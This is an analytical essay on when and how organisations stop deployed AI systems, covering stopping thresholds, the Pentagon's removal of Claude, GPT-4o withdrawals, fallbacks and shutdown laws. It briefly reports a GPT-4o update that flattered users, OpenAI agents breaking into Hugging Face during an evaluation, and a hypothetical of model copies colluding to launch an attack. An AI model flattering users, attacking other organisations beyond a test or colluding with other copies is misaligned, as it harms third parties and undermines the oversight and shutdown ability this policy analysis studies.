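Operators can reasonably object that stopping a system at every alarm would harm customers more than the faults would. Suppose a serious fault is present in 1 month out of 100. A monthly check detects 90 percent of real faults but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of months without a fault. After an alarm, the chance that the fault is real is only about 0.15 (0.009 / 0.0585). This is below the invented system's threshold of 0.22, even with the weights kept, so its operator should not stop it yet.

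The operator should still check again quickly. If a second, independent check of the same quality also finds a fault, the chance that the fault is real rises to about 77 percent. An operator that can restart for $1 million should then stop the system. One with a threshold of 0.90 would wait for a third check. But if it counts the restart cost only for false alarms, its threshold falls to 0.60 and it should stop too. Taking a day over the second check costs about $50,000 in expected harm, which is reasonable for avoiding a needless shutdown. The checks must be independent because two tests with the same blind spot may make the same mistake.

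The objection fails when the possible harm is large enough. If a real fault caused $100 million of harm a month, the thresholds would be about 0.02 with the weights kept and 0.09 without them. Either operator should then stop the system at the first alarm, even though five alarms in six would be false.

People may also have to use a system to find out whether it is harmful. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this can justify faster adoption, especially if society can withdraw the technology later. Suppose that in each of two periods a system provides a benefit of 2 and, if it is harmful, does damage of 10, and that using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. A planner who ignored the value of learning would use it only if the chance of harm were below 20 percent, but counting that value, without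 discounting the future, would raise the limit to about 33 percent. If adoption can't be undone, Gans finds more reason for caution, and for some levels of risk the best choice is partial adoption.

This is a better argument for trying a new system than for leaving a suspect one on. Once an alarm has been raised, the operator already has records of what the system did, and if it has kept the weights, it can test a copy without serving the public. Such tests may miss a fault that appears only with real users, so the operator could keep the system open to a small group of informed volunteers, which would produce some of the same evidence with much less harm.

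## What happened when organisations tried to stop using a deployed AI system?

Few organisations explain publicly why they stopped or kept using an AI system, so the best-documented cases are those that became disputes. The largest is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026, which followed a disagreement over terms of use rather than a malfunction. The case is therefore good evidence of the difficulty of giving up a system, but it reveals little about how operators treat one that misbehaves.

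### A dispute over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The prohibition was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or block particular uses.

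In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. The Pentagon answered that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

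Officials knew that it would take work to stop using Anthropic's AI. In February one of them said there would have to be "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the military to comply.

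### What leaving involved

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who calls swapping models simple. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply those networks.

Approval was expected to take much longer, because any new model on a classified network has to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In March, one contractor told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Most of the programmers in Kim's migration study had only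 a couple of files to change and no such reviews to pass.

Some software also needed rebuilding. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Other developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. In some offices, staff went back to querying data by hand with tools such as Excel. They evidently still knew how, which is unsurprising because Claude had been there for about two years at most. An official described the change as wasteful, and Saunders called it "a loss of productivity".

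Kahn was more concerned about users' tacit knowledge of Claude's quirks. She worried that users, especially those who knew Claude best, would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She made this prediction in the first days of the transition, and neither she nor the Pentagon has published error rates that would test it.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who pays for Claude privately and says that 20 minutes' work at home would take four hours on government systems. That comparison exaggerates the effect of losing Claude, because some of the gap would have remained even if the government platform had offered it. The official blamed the platform, which did not allow people to build agents or connect the model to their email.

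The ban affected some organisations more than others. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's cybersecurity model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

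### Who delayed, and why

A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. An IT contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Most people seem to have complied anyway, and one official explained that nobody wanted to end their career over it.

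Others delayed because they expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to switch quickly to another supplier or dismantle their use of Claude in a way that would let them return. Waiting of this kind is rational under Dixit's theory, because an organisation that replaced Claude and then had to restore it would pay for both changes. A settlement was also plausible. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban and told the company "we are very close here".

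The most common objections to replacing Claude were that it was better than the alternatives and that switching would be expensive. Hardly anyone gave lost knowledge as a reason to keep it. The complaint about losing agents comes closest, but those developers mainly stood to lose the work of fitting their prompts and code to Claude.

### A deadline that kept moving

The Pentagon missed its original target date, partly because it restarted the countdown. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through internal memos.

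| Date of order | Who issued it | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies again, in an almost identical memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory, for its own contractors | 1 September |

The order also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force did not issue its own version until 21 May, although the document was less than a page long. The laboratory's July memo gave contractors until 1 August just to report where they used Anthropic's products. Even reporting this could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude.

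On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). This was a little over seven months after the ban, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline and about a week after the last revised one. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. According to the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), nobody had explained the delay. The memos explain most of it, but they don't show whether Davies moved the deadline because the work was harder than expected or for legal reasons.

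Seven months is still much faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested. The Pentagon may have hurried the approvals, or Saunders's figure may apply to harder cases. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had a reason to say so because he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. In March, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

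The Pentagon's behaviour is hard to reconcile with its stated fears. In the March memo, Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". According to CBS News, the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Yet it allowed 180 days for removal and let Davies exempt critical work that had no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Sources told Reuters that the military had used Claude in the conflict with Iran and continued to do so after the blacklisting.

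Under the stopping rule, an operator that expected catastrophic harm should have stopped much sooner unless stopping was nearly as dangerous as continuing. Stopping may have been that dangerous in wartime without a tested fallback, or officials may not have thought Claude was very dangerous. The April memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

### What the courts decided

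Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Lin ruled for the company on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 27 August she gave judgment for it on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied it a fair process beforehand and had broken the law on supply-chain risks. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

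The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which considered the other law, refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Lin, however, had found that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in national security systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

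Neither court made the Pentagon keep Claude, and Lin wrote that it was free to choose its own supplier. But the lawsuits left contractors unsure whether they would later have to undo the removal, which may have slowed it.

A supplier can stop much faster than a customer, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June shows. After the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Eighteen days later, it was expected to reactivate them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). A supplier can switch off a model it hosts without knowing what each customer has built on it, while a customer that wants to leave has to find every place where it uses the model.

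### Three attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o was the quickest, and the only one prompted by a fault. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model flatter users. Within three days it had changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery and begun restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day. There was no campaign to keep the update, and users lost almost nothing when it was withdrawn, because they had barely got used to it and the previous version was still available.

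According to OpenAI's account of the episode, some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests and early users' ratings looked good. The testers' doubts mattered because OpenAI could still have avoided the problem by delaying the launch.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people had used GPT-4o for more than a year. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model within days. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI later acknowledged that some people needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

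OpenAI announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026, citing low use, and carried it out on 13 February. The protests were larger than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then, users had already had one warning and six months with the alternatives.

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts and in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them by theme and by the reasons people gave, using categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to analyse, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

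| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

The last category is the closest to lost knowledge. It includes ways of working a person had developed with the model, and the memory of past projects. Few posts relied on it, and 63 percent of those that did also mentioned trust or a relationship. Only 2.3 percent of all posts clear enough to analyse were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them, which suggests these users were trying to prevent the change rather than manage it.

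These figures cover posts by committed campaigners, because people who were happy to see GPT-4o go had no reason to use the hashtag. The percentages are shares of posts, not people, and the average account posted almost ten times. The automatic sorting left 23 percent of the analysed posts without a theme.

The restoration of GPT-4o in August is closer than the Pentagon case to the danger predicted in the argument about delayed shutdowns. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", yet it kept the older model available for another six months because users wanted it. If the harm alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o is real, some of it may have happened during those six months. However, in September OpenAI began passing some sensitive conversations to other models. The fear that kept GPT-4o running was mostly about losing a relationship,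 so storing the weights would not have satisfied people who wanted to keep talking to it.

### Horizon, which nobody could replace in time

Britain's Post Office has struggled for much longer with its accounting system, Horizon. Horizon is conventional software, not AI, but the case shows what can happen when an organisation has no substitute for a system it knows is faulty.

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Errors in the software made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran the branches. By 2015 British courts had convicted more than 900 of them, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office, on evidence that included Horizon's figures. For years, the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version had not been "remotely robust", though it accepted that the version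 then in use was much better.

Switching Horizon off would have left more than 11,000 branches unable to record sales, handle banking or pay out benefits. An attempt to replace it with a system from IBM had already failed. The Post Office then tried to build its own, but the estimated cost rose from about £180 million to more than £1 billion and the work fell years behind. It had planned to end its contract with Fujitsu in 2023, but was still paying the company to run Horizon in 2025, more than five years after the judgment.

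The Post Office was slow to replace Horizon because it depended on the system, not because it wanted to preserve the knowledge held in it. The Post Office's developers probably still had to rediscover much of what the old software did, as the Finnish accountants had to with theirs. Managers at first defended Horizon because admitting its faults would have discredited the prosecutions. After the judgment, they wanted to replace it but couldn't.

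Stopping the most harmful use of Horizon was far easier than replacing it. In 2015, the Post Office stopped bringing its own prosecutions based on Horizon's figures, while branches kept using the software for ordinary business. It could have stopped the prosecutions years earlier without any new software.

### Agents that attacked another company

OpenAI had a more urgent reason to stop using an AI system in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A developer can halt an internal test like this without withdrawing anything from its customers, so it needs no substitute, and the main effect is to delay research. Whatever OpenAI paused internally, in September it launched a personal agent for subscribers that can browse the web and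 make purchases. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would give up a popular product after a serious failure.

### How much a substitute explains

The cases with a customer-facing service to replace differ greatly in how long stopping took.

| System | Why it was to stop | Substitute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | It flattered users | The previous version, already tested in use | About a day |
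| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI had a newer model | GPT-5, which many users rejected | Immediate, but reversed within days |
| GPT-4o, 2026 | Few people still chose it | Newer models that users had been able to try for months | 15 days from the announcement |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | A dispute over terms of use | Rival models that still needed approval and integration | Just over seven months |
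| Horizon | It produced false accounts | None that worked | Still in use more than five years after the judgment |

Organisations stopped using an AI system faster when they had already installed a substitute that the affected people would accept. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI on the day of the ban but still needed months to approve new models and rebuild the software around them. GPT-5 was fully working in August 2025, but OpenAI still brought back the old model under pressure from users.

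Five cases are too few to show how much of the difference in speed this explains. The systems also differed in size, and OpenAI controlled its own service while the Pentagon had to coordinate contractors. OpenAI treated the flattering update as an urgent fault to fix within days, whereas the Pentagon started with a six-month timetable, so some of its seven months reflects that timetable rather than how fast it could have moved.

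Some of the feared losses occurred. Pentagon staff worked more slowly by hand, Palantir had to adapt its software, and some GPT-4o users lost a model they were attached to. But the longest forecasts of the Pentagon's delay were wrong. There are no public reports of a military operation failing because Claude was no longer available, though the Pentagon would probably keep such a failure secret. Nobody in these cases had to rebuild a lost capability from nothing. People resisted because they would lose a service they relied on or preferred, and they seldom claimed that the knowledge in it would disappear.

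## What makes a system cheaper to stop?

OpenAI had a substitute ready when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, but the Pentagon had no approved substitute when it had to give up Claude. An operator can prepare for a stop before anything goes wrong, but most preparations use resources even if the operator never has to stop the system.

### A weaker system on standby

A safe fallback reduces the loss of service when a system is stopped. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 to monitor its network for attacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch one. OpenAI notifies its cyberdefence customers and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, reformatting the prompts for the older model. It also makes its filters more sensitive to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the company puts human security experts on call to monitor the network alongside GPT-4.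 OpenAI restores GPT-5 once engineers have understood and fixed the fault. OpenAI and its customers have planned and tested all these steps in advance.

Similarly, American hospitals must run their backup generators under load every month to prepare for power cuts, because an idle generator can break down unnoticed. No AI provider appears to have published the results of a comparable drill, so the evidence for safe fallback comes mostly from other infrastructure and from a few quick rollbacks.

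The invented system used earlier to illustrate the stopping rule provides $2 million of benefit a month. If a fallback could do 80 percent of its work, a three-month stop would cost users $1.2 million in lost service instead of $6 million. An operator that expected to need one such stop every five years could justify spending almost $1 million a year to keep the fallback ready. If it had also kept the weights, the chance of a fault needed to justify stopping would fall from 0.22 to about 0.06.

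This assumes the older model is sound, but versions that share a pre-trained base may share a fault from its training data. If the fallback has an even chance of having the same fault, switching to it prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold doubles to about 0.13. In the cyberdefence example, GPT-4 would also have to detect attacks by a more capable model, which is a good reason to have people monitoring too.

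A fallback model from another developer offers limited protection because it may make the same mistakes as the system it replaces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. People or simple rule-based software are less likely to share a model's faults, though they may be slower or less capable.

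The older model may also have been retired. A plan that names particular versions soon goes out of date, and OpenAI is about to retire GPT-5 itself. If the provider has kept the older weights and working code to run them, it could load them onto the chips that the suspect model was using, but customers would have no service in the meantime. Where even an hour's interruption is dangerous, the fallback has to be running already, and the provider should not retire it until customers have tested a replacement.

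### Keeping the weights and the records

Keeping the weights makes it cheaper to bring the same model back. Storage is cheap, and Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of its released models. Security is the expensive part, because the owner has to protect the archive from thieves and from its own staff. It can keep encrypted copies offline, require two people to unlock them and record every use. These precautions slow a restart slightly, which matters little if customers have a fallback.

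Privacy law can limit how long an owner keeps the weights, because a model may have memorised personal information from its training data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, advises organisations to encrypt an archived model, restrict access to it and eventually delete it, as they would the raw data, unless they have checked the model thoroughly. A promise to keep weights forever may therefore conflict with European rules against holding personal data longer than necessary. *Govern*, part of NIST's guidance on AI risk, suggests deciding in advance where to store retired models and for how long.

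Records reduce the cost of running an old model again or training a replacement. They should include the training code and settings, the data sources, the system prompts and the software versions. The textbook chapter also recommends a final report on the system's performance, any unresolved problems and the reasons for retiring it. The best evidence for keeping such records is Birkler's study of restarted production lines, though the Fogbank case shows that records are not always enough.

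Customers need records too. tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Sunset Playbook Nobody Writes* (2026), an engineer's blog post, says that switching off a feature's connection to a model is easy, but that it takes three months to deal with the prompt, the automated grader, the test cases and the team's memory of past incidents. The post offers no data, but it fits Kim's finding that few programmers mentioned tests when they moved to a new model. A customer that keeps its test cases can try a replacement in an afternoon and will know sooner if the new model handles some requests worse.

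### Replaceable suppliers and longer notice

A customer can depend less on one supplier by using an abstraction layer, software that translates a program's requests into the form each supplier expects. Changing models may then require only a new setting. Kim found that programs with such a layer needed smaller fixes when a supplier retired a model, but that programmers did not make those fixes any earlier.

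A layer could still help in an emergency by reducing the work of switching. It doesn't help when programmers miss a retirement notice, but in an emergency everyone knows that they have to switch, so the amount of work matters more. Kim studied planned retirements, so this advantage remains untested. Customers who use a layer may also have to avoid features that only one supplier offers, and they still need to test their prompts on each model.

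Contracts can prevent some losses that software can't. In GovLoop's *The Missing Conversation*, the consultant Rhonda Farrell recommends that government agencies require AI suppliers to export their data, support a transition and place models in escrow. In escrow, a third party holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions, such as if the supplier goes bankrupt. This could save a customer's fine-tuned version, but a leading developer might refuse because every extra copy is another target for thieves. Escrow also doesn't help when the model itself is misbehaving.

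Longer notice gives customers time to move before a planned retirement, though Kim's study provides little evidence for this. The developer has to keep serving the old model for longer, and it can't give the same notice for a model that has become dangerous.

Retirement notices would probably work better if they were harder to miss. Before GitHub stopped accepting passwords from programs in 2020 and 2021, it rejected them for a few hours at a time, so that customers who had overlooked the announcement would see their software fail while there was still time to fix it. AI developers could do the same with a model they are about to retire. They would have to exempt customers such as hospitals, for whom even a short failure could be harmful.

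### Practice without the system

Regular practice is the only one of these measures that reduces deskilling. Aviation researchers have studied the problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots might retain these skills better if they stayed actively engaged while supervising the automation.

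The experiment was small and did not assign pilots to different amounts of practice. In a randomised trial, Anderson and colleagues (2019) assigned 167 health workers to practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals and tested them after a year.

| Practice | People tested | Share who performed excellently |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 26 | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 47 | 21% |
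| Every 12 months | 48 | 15% |

The monthly group was much smaller than the others. If less committed people had dropped out of it, the benefit of monthly practice would look larger than it was. Resuscitation is also a short physical routine, unlike most work people give to AI. Still, the trial supports frequent short sessions over a yearly refresher.

Working without AI on some days may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. The Polish endoscopists did that, and if the AI caused their decline, doctors may need practice with feedback on what they missed.

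Practice takes staff time, and clients may get worse results if people do live work that the system does better. Using old cases avoids the risk to clients. The Finnish accountants, for example, could have recalculated a few of the previous year's accounts by hand each winter and compared the results with the program's. This might also have revealed work the program was doing without anyone noticing.

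### What the rules require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework asks organisations to phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk or losing people's trust. NIST's more detailed guidance, *Manage*, suggests setting thresholds for switching a system off, reviewing backup arrangements regularly and deciding what a repaired system must achieve before it returns. These suggestions cover much of what a safe fallback needs, but NIST describes them as voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like.

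The Australian Government's firmer standard requires agencies to specify which parts of a system they are shutting down and why, analyse the effects on their operations, and inform employees, partners and users. The analysis must identify any alternatives needed to keep a service going. However, the standard's three criteria for a decommissioning plan don't require agencies to test those alternatives or check that their staff can still do the work. A plan written only after an agency decides to retire a system would also come too late for an emergency.

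If a national regulator finds that an AI system poses a risk and breaks the EU's AI Act, it can order the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. The European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents for ten years, but the Act does not require them to keep the weights or give customers a substitute. A customer as dependent as the Pentagon was on Claude would find a deadline of 15 working days very hard to meet.

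Banks in the EU have to prepare more thoroughly. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan the transfer and test the plan sufficiently. The rule presumably covers AI models that banks use for such functions. But a test designed for ordinary software might check only that a replacement answers requests, not whether it makes different mistakes from the old model.

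### The shutdown clause that California lost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

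California's SB 1047 would have required developers to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running, or require a fallback to reduce the disruption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law California passed instead, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement.

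A similar clause appeared in an early version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a bill meant mainly to protect people's right to use computers. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to return it to human control within a reasonable time, to consider the disruption that a shutdown might cause, and to test and review each year a plan for running the facility without AI. These requirements came close to a legal duty to have a safe fallback, but legislators deleted all of them. The enacted law, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that operators have a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's voluntary one.

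The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran revived the idea in Congress in July 2026, proposing to let homeland security officials order AI companies to shut down dangerous models (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). They announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. They would have to be able to stop a system, suspend particular users and shut the system down completely. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, including slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving dependent work to "a backup system or an earlier version".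 After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the weights and notify users as far as practicable. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

So the bill covers both fallback and storage, though it only requires officials to consider the fallback. It would not make a hospital or power company prepare its own substitute. It also excludes incidents during "structured testing", and whether that covers agents that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, is debatable. The draft is dated 13 July, ten days before the lawmakers announced it, so they may not have had the OpenAI incident in mind. In late November Lieu was still trying to get the bill through Congress before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

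### A checklist for afterwards

Frimpong has proposed a 13-step protocol for withdrawing AI systems, with evidence an auditor could check at each step. These are the steps most relevant to lost knowledge and to the decision to stop.

| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what would trigger a withdrawal | Written thresholds and a signed authorisation |
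| 1 | Preserves a record of what the system did | Archived outputs, decision logs and data |
| 5 | Looks for procedures that still assume the system exists | A comparison of working procedures before and after AI |
| 6 | Assesses whether staff have lost judgement | Training gaps, interviews and a review of decisions |
| 9 | Gives someone responsibility for the remaining risks | A named officer |

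Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so nobody knows what it would cost or whether it would help. The sixth step would probably be more useful while the system is still running, when staff have time to relearn what they have lost. Managers need only the trigger before switching a system off and can do most of the other steps afterwards. Having to finish all 13 steps first would make stopping more expensive.

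Frimpong sees a different obstacle. Organisations that follow the protocol would produce evidence that others could use against them. Few would adopt it voluntarily, so regulators or large customers would have to require it. Frimpong also wants some legal protection for organisations that report their failures honestly, as aviation has for incident reports. Without that protection, organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to adopt the protocol.

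### Would operators stop too often?

If stopping a system does little harm, operators may do it needlessly. NIST points out that a system can behave in ways its owner did not intend without becoming more dangerous. With the fallback described earlier, the operator of the invented system would stop it whenever the chance of a fault exceeded about 6 percent. The earlier monthly check raises an alarm about once every 17 months, and only 15 percent of those alarms are real. Because 15 percent is above the threshold, the operator would stop the system at every alarm, and most of the stops would be unnecessary.

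Three-month stops would still be worthwhile on average, since each would prevent about $4.5 million of expected harm and cost about $1.9 million. A quick second check would avoid most of the needless stops, and for a minor fault the operator could disable one function instead of the whole system.

The calculation leaves out people who might want a needless stop. An attacker who could trigger false alarms might move every customer of a cyberdefence model onto a weaker one just before an attack. Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company, and Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Developers might release riskier models if they thought they could easily withdraw them.

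Operators can guard against the first problem by verifying alarms and keeping the fallback strong enough to use. Preventing political misuse takes independent review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask officials to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and they would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill has no other procedure for ending an order once the company has fixed the fault, so a developer that could restart its model within hours might have to keep it off for much longer.
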